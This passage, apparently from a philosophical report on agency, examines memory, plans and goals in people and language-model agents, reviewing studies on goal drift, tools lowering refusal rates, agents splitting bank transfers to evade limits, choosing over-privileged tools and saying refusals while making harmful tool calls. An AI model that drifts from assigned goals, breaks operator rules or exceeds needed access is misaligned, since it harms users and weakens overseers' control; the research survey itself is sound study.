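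The fish experiment would also need the right comparison group. In the comments on *I can feel the light!*, a post about the infrared experiment, a reader suggested testing whether the trained rats could use visible light to find water with the detector switched off. Eric Thomson replied that comparing them with untrained rats would be unfair, because the trained ones already knew the chamber and how to get water from the ports. A fish that has learned to drive has likewise had many meals beside a pink board. Researchers should compare it with fish that got just as many pellets for swimming to a pink board in an ordinary pool. If both groups keep going to the board, the meals are enough to explain it without any effect from the wheels.

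In a simpler human version, researchers could let people keep the robotic thumb or the belt for a year with no instructions to use it, then ask for it back and see who offers to pay to keep it, and what they want it for. Someone who wants the thumb for carrying shopping should accept a good bag instead, but someone who has taken up a style of guitar playing that needs six fingers probably won't accept a substitute. Even so, she may have loved music before she had the thumb.

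Kagan and colleagues did not find robust learning from one session to the next in the Pong cultures. The cultures seemed to start learning the game again each time, so they couldn't be used in a test that lasted for weeks.

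## Whether memory and continued existence add agency

A system can last without carrying information forward, as the Pong cultures seemed to, and it can carry information forward without keeping to a plan. If the woman fits her boat with a device that logs every crossing, the boat carries information forward, but nothing on board uses the log to decide where to go. The woman keeps to a plan when she decides in March to visit her friend every Sunday until autumn and then does so.

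Writers on AI use "persistent" to describe both memory and goals. Mirsky (2025) says in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* that an artificial agent needs persistent memory, which carries context from one interaction to the next, and a "persistent mission", the goals it is meant to pursue throughout. A guide robot with such a mission refuses to lead a blind person in front of a car, even when that person tells it to. A robot could lack that mission even if it remembered every walk it had taken.

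### Bratman on plans

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention is more than a strong desire. Suppose the woman wants to visit her friend on Saturday and also wants to mend her roof. While these are only desires, she can keep weighing them all week. Once she decides to visit, the question is settled unless something important changes. She works out when to leave to catch the current and turns down a neighbour who wants to borrow the boat that day, and her friend can buy fish for two. Bratman thinks people need plans because they have little time to deliberate and have to coordinate with other people and with their own later actions.

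A cat that acts on its present desires can steer toward a mouse, but it presumably can't decide today what it will do on Saturday and arrange other things around that. In Bratman's view, a creature that gains the ability to plan gains a further kind of agency, though it was already an agent in a simpler way.

Most plans serve aims that a person already has, but a plan can also create a direction when existing desires don't settle one. Suppose the woman equally likes two landing places near her friend's house. On Monday she picks the upper one and tells her friend to meet her there. By Saturday her behaviour tends toward the upper landing, although she never preferred it. She has a new instrumental aim, which depends on memory or at least on a written note.

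It is harder to explain why she should keep to the plan if by Saturday she would rather stay at home. Bratman doesn't think deciding to do something automatically creates a reason to do it, since people could then make any foolish act reasonable by deciding on it. He appeals instead to the benefits of not reopening every question, and in later work to whether she would regret having given up the plan. Both explanations depend on her caring about more than what she wants at the moment.

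### Korsgaard on acting as one person

Korsgaard's *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989) makes a stronger claim, that acting at all requires a person to treat herself as one agent over time. She was replying to Derek Parfit, who held that a person's continued existence consists only in physical and psychological connections, such as memories and intentions, and that someone might reasonably care less about a distant future self if those connections are weak.

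Korsgaard first considers a single moment in which the woman wants both to row upstream and to drift. She has only one body and can't do both, so she has to decide as one agent, whether or not there is a single self inside her. Korsgaard then extends the argument to longer periods, because actions take time. Someone who hoists a sail counts on herself to be holding the rope a minute later, and someone who takes up a career or a friendship counts on herself for years. Korsgaard argues that anyone who chooses these things already identifies with the person who will carry them out. On this view, people are each one agent over time because they have one life to lead, and they don't need a deeper fact about identity.

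The argument seems to establish only as much unity as the action needs. Hoisting a sail takes a minute, so it gives the woman no reason to identify with herself at eighty. A relay runner also counts on the next runner to finish the race, but doesn't think they are the same person. Korsgaard could reply that the runners act as a team and that the team is the agent. But that makes unity a form of cooperation, which separate people or separate runs of a program might also achieve.

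### Patient K.C.

If acting for the future requires recalling past episodes or imagining future ones, severe amnesia should prevent it. A man known as K.C. lost nearly all of his hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, after a motorcycle accident in 1981. He could no longer recall events from his own life. According to *Memory as Social Glue*, he kept his general intelligence, his language, much of the factual knowledge he had learned before the accident, and his working memory, which holds information briefly while a person uses it.

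*Individuals with amnesia are not stuck in time* (Kwan, 2015) quotes an interview in which the psychologist Endel Tulving asked K.C. what he would be doing the next day. After 15 seconds, K.C. said he didn't know. He said that trying to answer was like being told to find a chair in an empty room.

Kwan, Craver and colleagues (2012), in *Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel*, asked him to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. The later sum was $100 or $2,000, and the delay ranged from a week to ten years. People usually value money less the longer they have to wait for it, and psychologists often describe this with the curve

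$$V = \frac{M}{1 + kT}$$

where *M* is the amount, *T* the delay, *k* the person's discount rate and *V* what the delayed amount is worth to them now. If *k* is 0.01 per day, $100 in 100 days is worth $50 today.

K.C.'s choices between immediate and delayed money depended on the amounts and the delay. Someone confined to the present might have taken the immediate money every time. Shayna Rosenbaum, the study's senior author, told YFile, York University's news site, that a person who couldn't imagine the future might also have chosen to wait every time. K.C.'s discount rate and consistency were both within the range of 18 healthy men. When Kwan compared him with 20 controls in her dissertation, he was at about the 50th percentile for the $100 reward and the 63rd for the $2,000 one, where a higher percentile means that waiting reduced the reward's value less. Five other people with amnesia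 were all between the 25th and 81st percentiles. K.C. said that he relied on a "gut feeling", and the only use he could suggest for the money was to put it in the bank.

One man's results can show that normal choices are possible after such an injury, but not that the injury had no effect on him. Nobody had measured K.C.'s discount rate before the accident, and he and others say he was a thrill-seeker then. The money was also imaginary, and he could see both options while he chose. He could rely on general knowledge, for example that $2,000 is a lot and ten years is a long wait.

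In a later experiment, Patt, Hunsberger and colleagues (2023), in *The Hippocampus Contributes to Temporal Discounting*, made people sit through the delays. Seven patients with damage to the hippocampus and 16 controls chose between seeing a photograph immediately with black lines across it and seeing the whole photograph after a wait of up to 25 seconds. The controls became less willing to wait as the delay grew. The patients mostly kept waiting, so in one sense they were less tied to the present than the controls. A wait of 25 seconds or less was enough to halve the value of the whole photograph for 13 of the 16 controls, but for only two of the seven patients. The two groups made similar choices in a version with imaginary money.

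The patients rated the photographs as highly as the controls did, so they seem to have had the same aim but been worse at weighing it against the wait. Patt and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus combines the experience of a delay with the experience of its reward, and that people draw on this in later decisions. The sample was small, and the researchers had to retest three patients because their first results may not have been valid, but an analysis of the original data led to much the same conclusion.

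People may not need to imagine the future to act on thoughts of it. In *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice*, Kwan, Craver and colleagues gave cues about personal future events to six people with amnesia. Most of them became more willing to wait for a larger reward, as healthy people do, though they had trouble imagining the events in detail. Palombo and colleagues had found no such effect in their own patients, so this result is less secure than the finding about ordinary choices.

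K.C. chose money for a future he couldn't picture, which fits Korsgaard's view that unity over time is practical and doesn't depend on recollection. But the task didn't measure whether he identified with the man who would receive the money, and people can also choose a later reward for somebody else. The results are even weaker evidence about Bratman's kind of agency, because K.C. never had to keep a decision. Researchers could have tested this by having him choose on Monday to wait for the $2,000, offering him $500 on Thursday to change his mind, and checking whether the earlier choice made any difference. He would probably have needed a written note to know about his earlier choice.

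### Stateless models and stored text

Language model agents constantly depend on written notes. The model produces text in response to text, and a surrounding program carries out the actions specified in its output, then calls the model again. Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position* that such systems aren't normal agents. The model is *stateless*, meaning it stores no record of one call for use in the next. A program can save earlier exchanges in a database and insert them into the next prompt, but this doesn't update the model. "Memory is just another form of context," they write.

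They distinguish staying the same agent within one session (continuity) from staying the same agent across sessions (persistence). They think stored text guarantees neither. The model picks its words partly at random, so the same record can lead to different actions. A small change of wording can also have a large effect. The number of agents is unclear too, because two agents may share one model and read from overlapping databases, and one agent may switch databases halfway through a task.

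The functional reply is that anything that plays the role of memory is memory. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* treats the agent as the whole loop, in which a stateless model repeatedly perceives, reasons and acts while the system around it accumulates state. Suppose an agent has to order 100 chairs in batches of ten and writes the total to a file after each order. After the fourth order the file contains the number 40, so on the next call the model orders another ten. If somebody deletes the file, the model may start again from zero, and if somebody changes the 40 to 100, it stops too soon. The file affects what the agent does, just as a person's memory of the first four orders would affect what they do.

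Perrier and Bennett consider the objection that only function matters. They answer that a human persists however anyone describes them, whereas a language model agent depends on descriptions. This difference is real, but it concerns how easily the agent's identity can change. Otto, who keeps his memories in a notebook, would also be easy to mislead, but he would still be an agent if somebody altered a page. Perrier and Bennett's point about reliability is stronger. A stored goal helps only if the model acts on it after reading it, and no argument about what counts as memory can show that it will.

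Korsgaard's argument suggests one way to count these agents. A thousand copies of a model might manage a thousand investment funds at once, and they don't have to agree. But the successive calls that manage one fund must produce a single set of trades, much as the woman has to settle on one course of action for her one body. So the series of calls is a better candidate for an agent than the model is. Korsgaard would probably require more, because in her account an agent has to regard the later actions as its own.

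### Keeping an assigned goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured whether such a series of calls keeps the goal it starts with. They told a model to manage stocks for an imaginary firm, with a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it held. Each step was one quarter of trading. The model also received news stories and stakeholder emails that favoured the opposing goal of profit, but none ordered it to change goals. The researchers called any departure from the assigned goal *goal drift*. If the model put 80% of its budget into suitable stocks without this pressure and 60% with it, the drift score was 0.2.

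All four models drifted. When the prompt stated that the goal was profit, their drift scores after 30 steps ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. A firmer prompt, which described profit as the only goal, greatly reduced these scores.

In another version, the model was to pursue profit for a while as a means to reducing emissions later. This tests whether the means becomes an end, as Mill described in the love of money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched back to buying low-emission stocks even after 64 steps of pursuing profit, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from the emissions goal after only 16. The models were more likely to keep unsuitable stocks they already owned than to buy new unsuitable ones.

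The models seem to have drifted because they imitated what the record showed them doing before, not because of time alone. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, the models mostly drifted much less. When Arike and colleagues instead kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. Most of the correlations behind the imitation explanation weren't statistically significant, and they call the evidence suggestive.

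Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with models released in 2025, and these showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. They scored each model by where its money was at a given step:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{\text{suitable} - \text{unsuitable}}{\text{total}}$$

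A fund with 70% of its budget in suitable stocks and 30% in unsuitable ones scores 0.3. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had resisted the pressure when they started afresh, but they generally increased the drift they inherited. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the assigned goal. After a longer run in which the goal changed partway through, several models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the old ones.

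The inherited record gave these models a direction that no one would have expected from the prompt or their own earlier behaviour. In that limited sense, stored information can create a direction as well as preserve one. Menon and colleagues also found that some models kept an old goal after the prompt had changed. They had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the original prompt to make reducing emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on seeking profit. The version of Claude that reasons before it answers usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. The same tendency to follow the record can therefore look like drift when the record has changed, or like persistence when the prompt has changed.

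It is less clear that any of these models acquired a new aim. GPT-4o mini bought the wrong stocks, and when Arike and colleagues asked for its goal at the end, it usually named one closer to profit. But it may have been imitating its record of trades in that answer too. Deleting that record, while leaving the prompt and the stocks as they were, could test this. If the model returned to cutting emissions, its new direction would have existed only in the record. Similarly, a fish that drives from habit has learned a route without coming to want the board.

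*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that agents with a written plan still stray from it, because drift builds up through steps that each look reasonable. If an agent is checked only at the end, it may already have wasted a great deal of work. *Push Your Agent* (2026) tests whether agents keep working until they have completed a stated number of items, and finds that even strong systems have difficulty reaching high counts. Some of the agents it tests have added memory, but their other software differs too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of memory. In Bratman's terms, these agents can write a plan and read it back, but the plan doesn't reliably settle what they do next.

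People have the same difficulty over longer periods. Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who will inherit land in several years and means to give it to the peasants. He expects his ideals to fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to. At fifty he may remember exactly what he wanted at twenty-five but no longer want it, and the plan survives because his wife holds him to it. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* similarly proposes training a second agent to watch a language model agent as it works and correct it when it drifts.

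The nobleman's ideals were his own, whereas Arike and colleagues assigned every goal in a prompt. Their results don't show how firmly an agent would keep a goal it had acquired in training. Deleting the prompt and the record would not remove such a goal from the model.

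## Language models given tools

A language model's *weights* are the numbers that determine how it continues a text, and any goal it acquired in training must depend on them. Developers can connect a model to a search engine or a bank account without changing its weights, so researchers can observe the effect of adding a capability and nothing else. They can't do this with a goldfish, because its brain changes as it learns to drive.

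### Tools in a loop

Software engineers call a language model with tools an agent. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, had avoided the word because people used it in so many ways. He settled on this definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (LLM stands for large language model.)

Suppose the woman with the boat asks a model to find a calm day next week and tell her friend when to expect her. The surrounding software, called the *harness*, sends the model her request and descriptions of two tools, one for looking up forecasts and one for sending messages. The model can only produce text, so it writes the name of the forecast tool and the dates it needs. The harness looks up the forecast, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. Tuesday's forecast is calm, so the model writes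 a call to the message tool, and the harness sends the message. The harness keeps running the model until it writes an answer with no tool calls. Here the forecast tool is a sensor and the message tool is an effector.

Willison left "set by a user" out of his definition because one model can set another's goal. He doesn't think these systems have the agency that people have, because AI agents can't form their own goals or take responsibility for what they do. He uses "agent" to name a way of building software.

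### Whether the loop makes an agent

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models*, deny that language models are autonomous agents. Barandiaran co-wrote the 2009 definition based on self-maintenance, and tools don't obviously help a model meet its conditions. Sending the message about Tuesday to the wrong person doesn't damage the model's weights, and the loop doesn't start until somebody sends a request. A model that had to pay for its own computers by doing useful work would come closer to meeting the conditions, much as the solar panel brought the boat closer.

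Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, propose a threshold for agency that doesn't require life or consciousness. They think some things must be up to an agent, as it can be up to a cat whether to push a glass off a table. What the cat does depends on its surroundings, its abilities and what it has learned in its own life, and its actions change these in turn. An agent must also develop goals beyond the ones it started with. Bacteria, the standard example of an agent under the 2009 definition, don't meet this threshold, because van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think a single-celled organism reacts according to its kind and not its individual experience.

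Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil apply the threshold to Coscientist, a system in which the language model GPT-4 could search the web, read technical documentation, run code and operate laboratory equipment. It carried out real chemical reactions from a short instruction. They conclude that it falls short because it can't add to its four tools and keeps nothing from one experiment to the next. They think the characters in Smallville, a simulated town, do meet the threshold inside the simulation. Each character is a language model with a growing record of its own experiences. One character invited nine others to a Valentine's party, and those who accepted changed their plans for the day. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil suggest that a system with tools like Coscientist's and a record like the characters' might be an agent in the real world if it could also learn to use new tools or write its own.

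On this account, more equipment could create an agent. But the new goals that the threshold requires don't have to be final goals. One of their examples is a capuchin monkey that learns to crack food open with a stone and then tries the stone on other objects. They count this as developing new goals, though the monkey is probably still looking for food.

In *An Eye for an ’I’*, Miller (2025) makes a stronger claim for equipment, that an agent must be able to sense and manipulate its world. Miller allows that some models are already low-level agents and argues that better senses and more control over the world would raise their level. Much of this increase is what this report calls reach, because the models would predict more accurately and affect more things. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* argues that a model, memory and tools are not enough to make an agent, because a system can have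 all three and still lack lasting commitments.

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that the search for a threshold is mistaken, because agency is something people attribute to one another, not a property that a model could gain. They also warn that companies benefit from calling their products agents, because this can shift blame from them to the software. The warning is reasonable, but a model with a payment tool can move money whatever anyone calls it, and researchers can measure how often it moves money that it shouldn't.

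### Attaching tools and retraining a model

A language model's weights already give a probability to every continuation of every text, including texts that describe tools that didn't exist when its training ended. The model's rule therefore doesn't have to be extended to cover a new tool, as a thermostat's would to cover a new fan. Attaching a payment tool leaves the model's rule unchanged but gives some of its outputs new effects, so that a line of text can now move $500.

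The model may still behave differently once it has the tool, because the description of the tool is part of the text it responds to. In that case the tool has brought out a disposition already in the weights. If somebody removes the tool and clears the text, the model is exactly as it was before. A new direction can therefore last at most as long as the record of the run, as with the goal drift that models inherited from a trading history.

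Training a model to use tools does change its weights. This is more like the woman's summer on the river, and it could leave the model with a new aim that remains after the tools are removed.

Comparing a released model with and without tools may not show whether the tools create agency, because developers often train models to use tools before releasing them. The comparison may instead reveal tendencies that this earlier training produced.

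### One model in chat and with tools

Most of these comparisons measure how often a model refuses harmful requests. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly available models on the same harmful requests in several settings. In the first, the model could only reply in words. In another, it could see descriptions of tools for carrying out the request but was told to answer in prose. In the last, it had the tools and was told to use them.

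| Model | Refusals in chat | Tools visible, told to answer in prose | Told to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 40% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 73% | 30% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94% | 85% | 78% |

Across the eight models, refusal rates fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points from the first setting to the last. Telling a model that it was an agent, without showing it any tools, made little difference. Showing it the tools accounted for 35% to 88% of that drop.

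Rodríguez and colleagues found evidence in models' internal activity that they still register harm when given tools, rather than being too distracted by the tool descriptions. From chats, the researchers derived a measure that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. It still worked well when tools were present, scoring between 0.76 and 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But tools raised the level of harm needed to produce a refusal. With tools, the models tended to refuse only the worst requests, whereas in chat they refused even those that registered as only mildly harmful.

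This doesn't look like a new aim. A direction has to hold when circumstances change, including when a model gains a tool. If a model stops refusing once it can carry out a request, its refusals in chat were never good evidence of a general direction away from harm. They may have shown only a tendency to write refusals in conversations. Rodríguez and colleagues say they can't tell which stage of training produced the difference. They also had to word the requests slightly differently and count refusals differently in each setting, which may account for part of the gap.

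In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two older models the same prompts with and without a transfer tool. They asked the models to make bank transfers under a limit of $1,000 per transaction and a ban on splitting payments to get around it. Without the tool, Llama 3.1 never recommended breaking the rules. With it, Llama broke them or tried to in 63% of the plain requests and 85% of those that described the transfer as an internal adjustment. With the tool, Mistral 7B followed the rules in every plain request but broke them in 76% of the others, so having the tool was not enough by itself to produce violations.

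An inconsistency in the researchers' own example makes these results harder to trust. They set the models to give the same output for the same input, and compared a version that blocked forbidden transfers with one that allowed them. They say both versions looked the same to the model. But in the example, the model split a $2,000 payment in one version and tried to send it whole in the other, before it could have detected which version it was in.

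The instructions given with tools can affect a model's behavior as much as the tools do. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models tools and requests matching those the models had refused in chat. Between 10% and 52% of these requests led to an unsafe action. For Gemma 3, the figure was 25% with neutral instructions and 3% with a reminder about safety. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found that changing the instructions shifted the share of safe runs by 21 percentage points in the least affected of six leading models and by 57 in the most affected. All six sometimes refused a request in words while making the tool call they should have refused.

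A tool can also have an effect when it adds no capability. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models that can process images, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models could zoom in on a picture, label its contents, read any text in it or run code on it. All eleven failed more often to refuse harmful requests with these tools than without them, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. The researchers then gave models a fake zoom that returned the original picture. The failure rate was 34.2% with one zoom and 34.0% with the other, so what the models saw through the tool did not cause the failures.

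Takehi and colleagues think that the text produced by tool use buries the harmful request. They found that failures increased with the number of tool calls, but this is weak evidence because a model that is going to help has more use for tools than one that is going to refuse. They got better evidence by repeating the original request and picture just before the final answer, which reduced failures by 7.6% on average. The disposition to refuse was apparently still there, and a more recent prompt was needed to bring it out.

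The effect can also go the other way. *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety (2026)* reports that using an image tool made a small vision model's answers safer. Tools seem to change how readily a model refuses, but the direction and size of the change depend on the model and the setting.

### Training on agent tasks

Tools may bring out different behaviour from the same weights, but training a model to use tools can also change how it tends to behave. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) took models already trained to refuse harmful requests and trained them further on tasks such as navigating websites and writing code. The models became more likely to carry out harmful tasks and less likely to refuse them, though nobody had meant to teach them this.

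Training may have strengthened the models' tendency to finish any task they are given, or weakened their tendency to refuse. Either change could explain this result without the models having acquired a preference for harm. Hahm and colleagues restored many refusals by adding a suitable opening phrase to the model's response, without hurting its performance on harmless tasks. This suggests that the training had made refusal harder to trigger without removing it.

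It is also unclear whether the tools contributed to the weaker refusals. Further training on any harmless material might weaken refusals if the material never includes a request the model should refuse. Researchers could check by giving a second group of models the same amount of training on ordinary conversation. The goldfish experiment needed the same kind of comparison group.

*Search Engines Never Say No (2026)* gives a more specific example of how rewards can shape tool use. It tests models on questions that the available documents can't answer. When an ordinary search tool returned irrelevant passages, three models (two versions of Qwen3 and Claude Haiku 4.5) declined to answer in only 24% of cases. When the tool reported that it had found nothing suitable, they declined in 84%. Search-R1, a model whose training rewarded exact answers and never rewarded "unknown", declined in fewer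 than 1% of cases even when the tool reported finding nothing suitable. Its training had apparently given it a direction toward answering, whether or not the tool had found an answer.

But a model may ignore the tool's report for reasons other than its training. The figure for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%, while an instruction in the prompt raised it to 17.3%. To isolate the effect of Search-R1's reward, researchers would have to train an otherwise identical model that was also rewarded for admitting that it didn't know.

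### Offering a model a tool it shouldn't use

Another way to study a model's aims is to offer it a harmful tool alongside a safe one and see which it uses. In *PropensityBench (2025)*, OpenAI's o3 used the harmful tool in 2.2% of cases under standard conditions, and o4-mini in 7.8%. Under pressure, the highest rate among the models was 59.3%. More capable models were not inherently safer.

If a model's aim were to cause harm for its own sake, pressure shouldn't make much difference, since the model could have used the harmful tool at any time. A model that uses the harmful tool mainly when the safe one isn't working is probably pursuing its assigned task, though the choice is still dangerous.

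The same reasoning applies to tools that are merely more powerful than necessary. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection? (2026)* describes a test with 544 scenarios. In one, the task is to change an employee's manager in a personnel system. Any of six tools can do this, but some carry unnecessary risks. An ordinary tool is always sufficient, so a model never needs a risky one for its assigned goal. This makes the test something like the bridge in the boat example.

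*When Lower Privileges Suffice (2026)* reports that most of the eleven models tested used needlessly powerful tools to some extent, though Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in under 10% of cases. The models turned to stronger tools much more often after an ordinary one had failed. In the main version of the test, a second attempt with the ordinary tool would work, but the model doesn't know this. Switching to a stronger tool is what we would expect from something trying to finish the task.

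The version in which every tool works the first time is a better test of whether a model aims to have power. If the model still picked the most powerful tool, its assigned goal would explain the choice less well. The model might only be following the order of the list or choosing a familiar name, so researchers would have to vary those too.

### The same scenarios with different models

Language models given the same tools behave differently, which suggests that tools don't create aims. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) asked four models to decide whether to deploy a system and offered each the same chance to look at safety evidence first. Claude Opus 4.8 looked nearly every time, o3 skipped the evidence most often, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were in between.

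In this experiment, the models could choose whether to use a sensor, at a cost that varied. They used it more when a problem would be serious and less when it cost more, as an ideal decision-maker would. But raising the stated chance of a problem from 10% to 70% changed how often they used it by at most 21 percentage points. This is odd because they mostly appealed to expected value in their explanations, and expected value depends on probability as much as on severity.

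Takehi and colleagues also gave the image models they tested the same tools and harmful requests. With the tools, GPT-5.4 failed to refuse 16.8% of the time on average, while AdaReasoner, a small model trained specifically to use tools, failed to refuse 71.2% of the time. Without the tools, the rates were 14.6% and 66.3%, so most of the difference was already there.

These results suggest that a model's disposition matters more than the tools, which all the models had. They also fit Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, in that systems able to do many of the same things can tend toward different results. But the models also differ in ability, which makes the failure rates hard to interpret. A weaker model may help with a harmful request because it doesn't recognise the harm, so it could fail more often than a stronger model even if both had the same disposition to refuse whatever they recognised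 as harmful.

A stronger model might also behave well only because it recognised the test. Researchers could partly separate ability from disposition by first asking each model which requests are harmful. If AdaReasoner still helped with most of the requests it had identified as harmful, an inability to recognise harm would be a poor explanation for its behaviour.

### Measuring goal-directedness apart from ability

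Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, developed a way to make a similar separation. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

$$GD = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

Each *R* is an average return, where a return is the total reward the model earns on the task. The actual return is what the model achieves, the random return is what it would get by acting at random, and the full return is what it would get by making full use of its capabilities. If a model's actual return is 8, its random return is 5 and its full return is 10, its goal-directedness is (8 − 5) / (10 − 5) = 0.6. A weak model that makes full use of its capabilities scores 1, which can be much higher than the score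 of a strong model that doesn't.

The measure also distinguishes being able to achieve more from pursuing a goal more strongly. Suppose a new tool raises the full return to 15 and leaves the random return at 5. If the model now achieves 11, its score is still 0.6, so it gets more done but is no more goal-directed. If it ignores the tool and achieves 8 again, its score drops to 0.3, even though its behavior hasn't changed.

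To calculate the full return, Everitt and colleagues had to find out what each model could do. They used a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each reading had a small random error, so it needed several to get a good estimate. The researchers separately asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall its tower would be if it measured every block with the same accuracy and chose the two that seemed tallest.

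In a second task, the model received the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. In a third, it also had to build the towers, while one action in five went wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appeared. The last task combined all of this with the unreliable measurements.

Most of the eight models didn't make full use of their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The most common failing was taking too few measurements. Every model measured a block fewer times when finding its height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them.

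Good's theorem makes this surprising, because the models could take readings without penalty. They had a good sensor but didn't use it enough. Encouraging them to "really go for it" helped, but the model that the researchers tested this way still performed below its capability.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and ability alone didn't explain how goal-directed a model was. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building the towers it was asked for, but no better than the others when it also had to decide what to build. These results are some evidence that goal-directedness is a stable property of a model. But all the tasks involved blocks, and the models date from early 2025 or before, so we can learn little about current models from the scores.

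The measure covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early might then be pursuing brevity effectively, and its low score would show that it had another aim rather than that it was bad at pursuing aims.

### A key without a door

A model may also fail because it has a mistaken picture of its situation. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to check for this by examining a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, to move through mazes to a goal square one step at a time, with the whole maze shown as text. They then trained a separate program to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal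 activity.

The reconstructed maps usually placed the model and the goal in about the right area but showed the walls poorly. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were the best available according to these maps. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 58% would have been correct in the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the maze, not from a failure to pursue the goal.

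Some of these matches must be luck, since there are only four possible moves and often more than one is good. The model's moves fitted the real maze slightly better than the reconstructed one, so the reconstruction can't be an exact copy of whatever guided the model. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity directly, simple changes didn't reliably affect its moves. They can read a rough map from the model, but they haven't shown that the model uses it to choose its moves.

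The researchers also tested whether the model would keep pursuing a means that was no longer useful. In one set of mazes, the model had to collect a key to get through a locked door, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. In mazes with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key in 67% of runs.

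Removing the door is like building the bridge, and by that test the model has a slight tendency to pursue keys for their own sake. It didn't acquire this tendency by using keys in the experiment, because its weights never changed. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it comes from training text in which keys are associated with progress in games. If so, the tendency is more like a habit than a desire for keys, and it might weaken if the prompt called the same object a pebble. To test whether using keys can create such a tendency, a researcher would have to train one copy of a model on mazes with locked doors and another on mazes without them, then compare the two when there are no doors.
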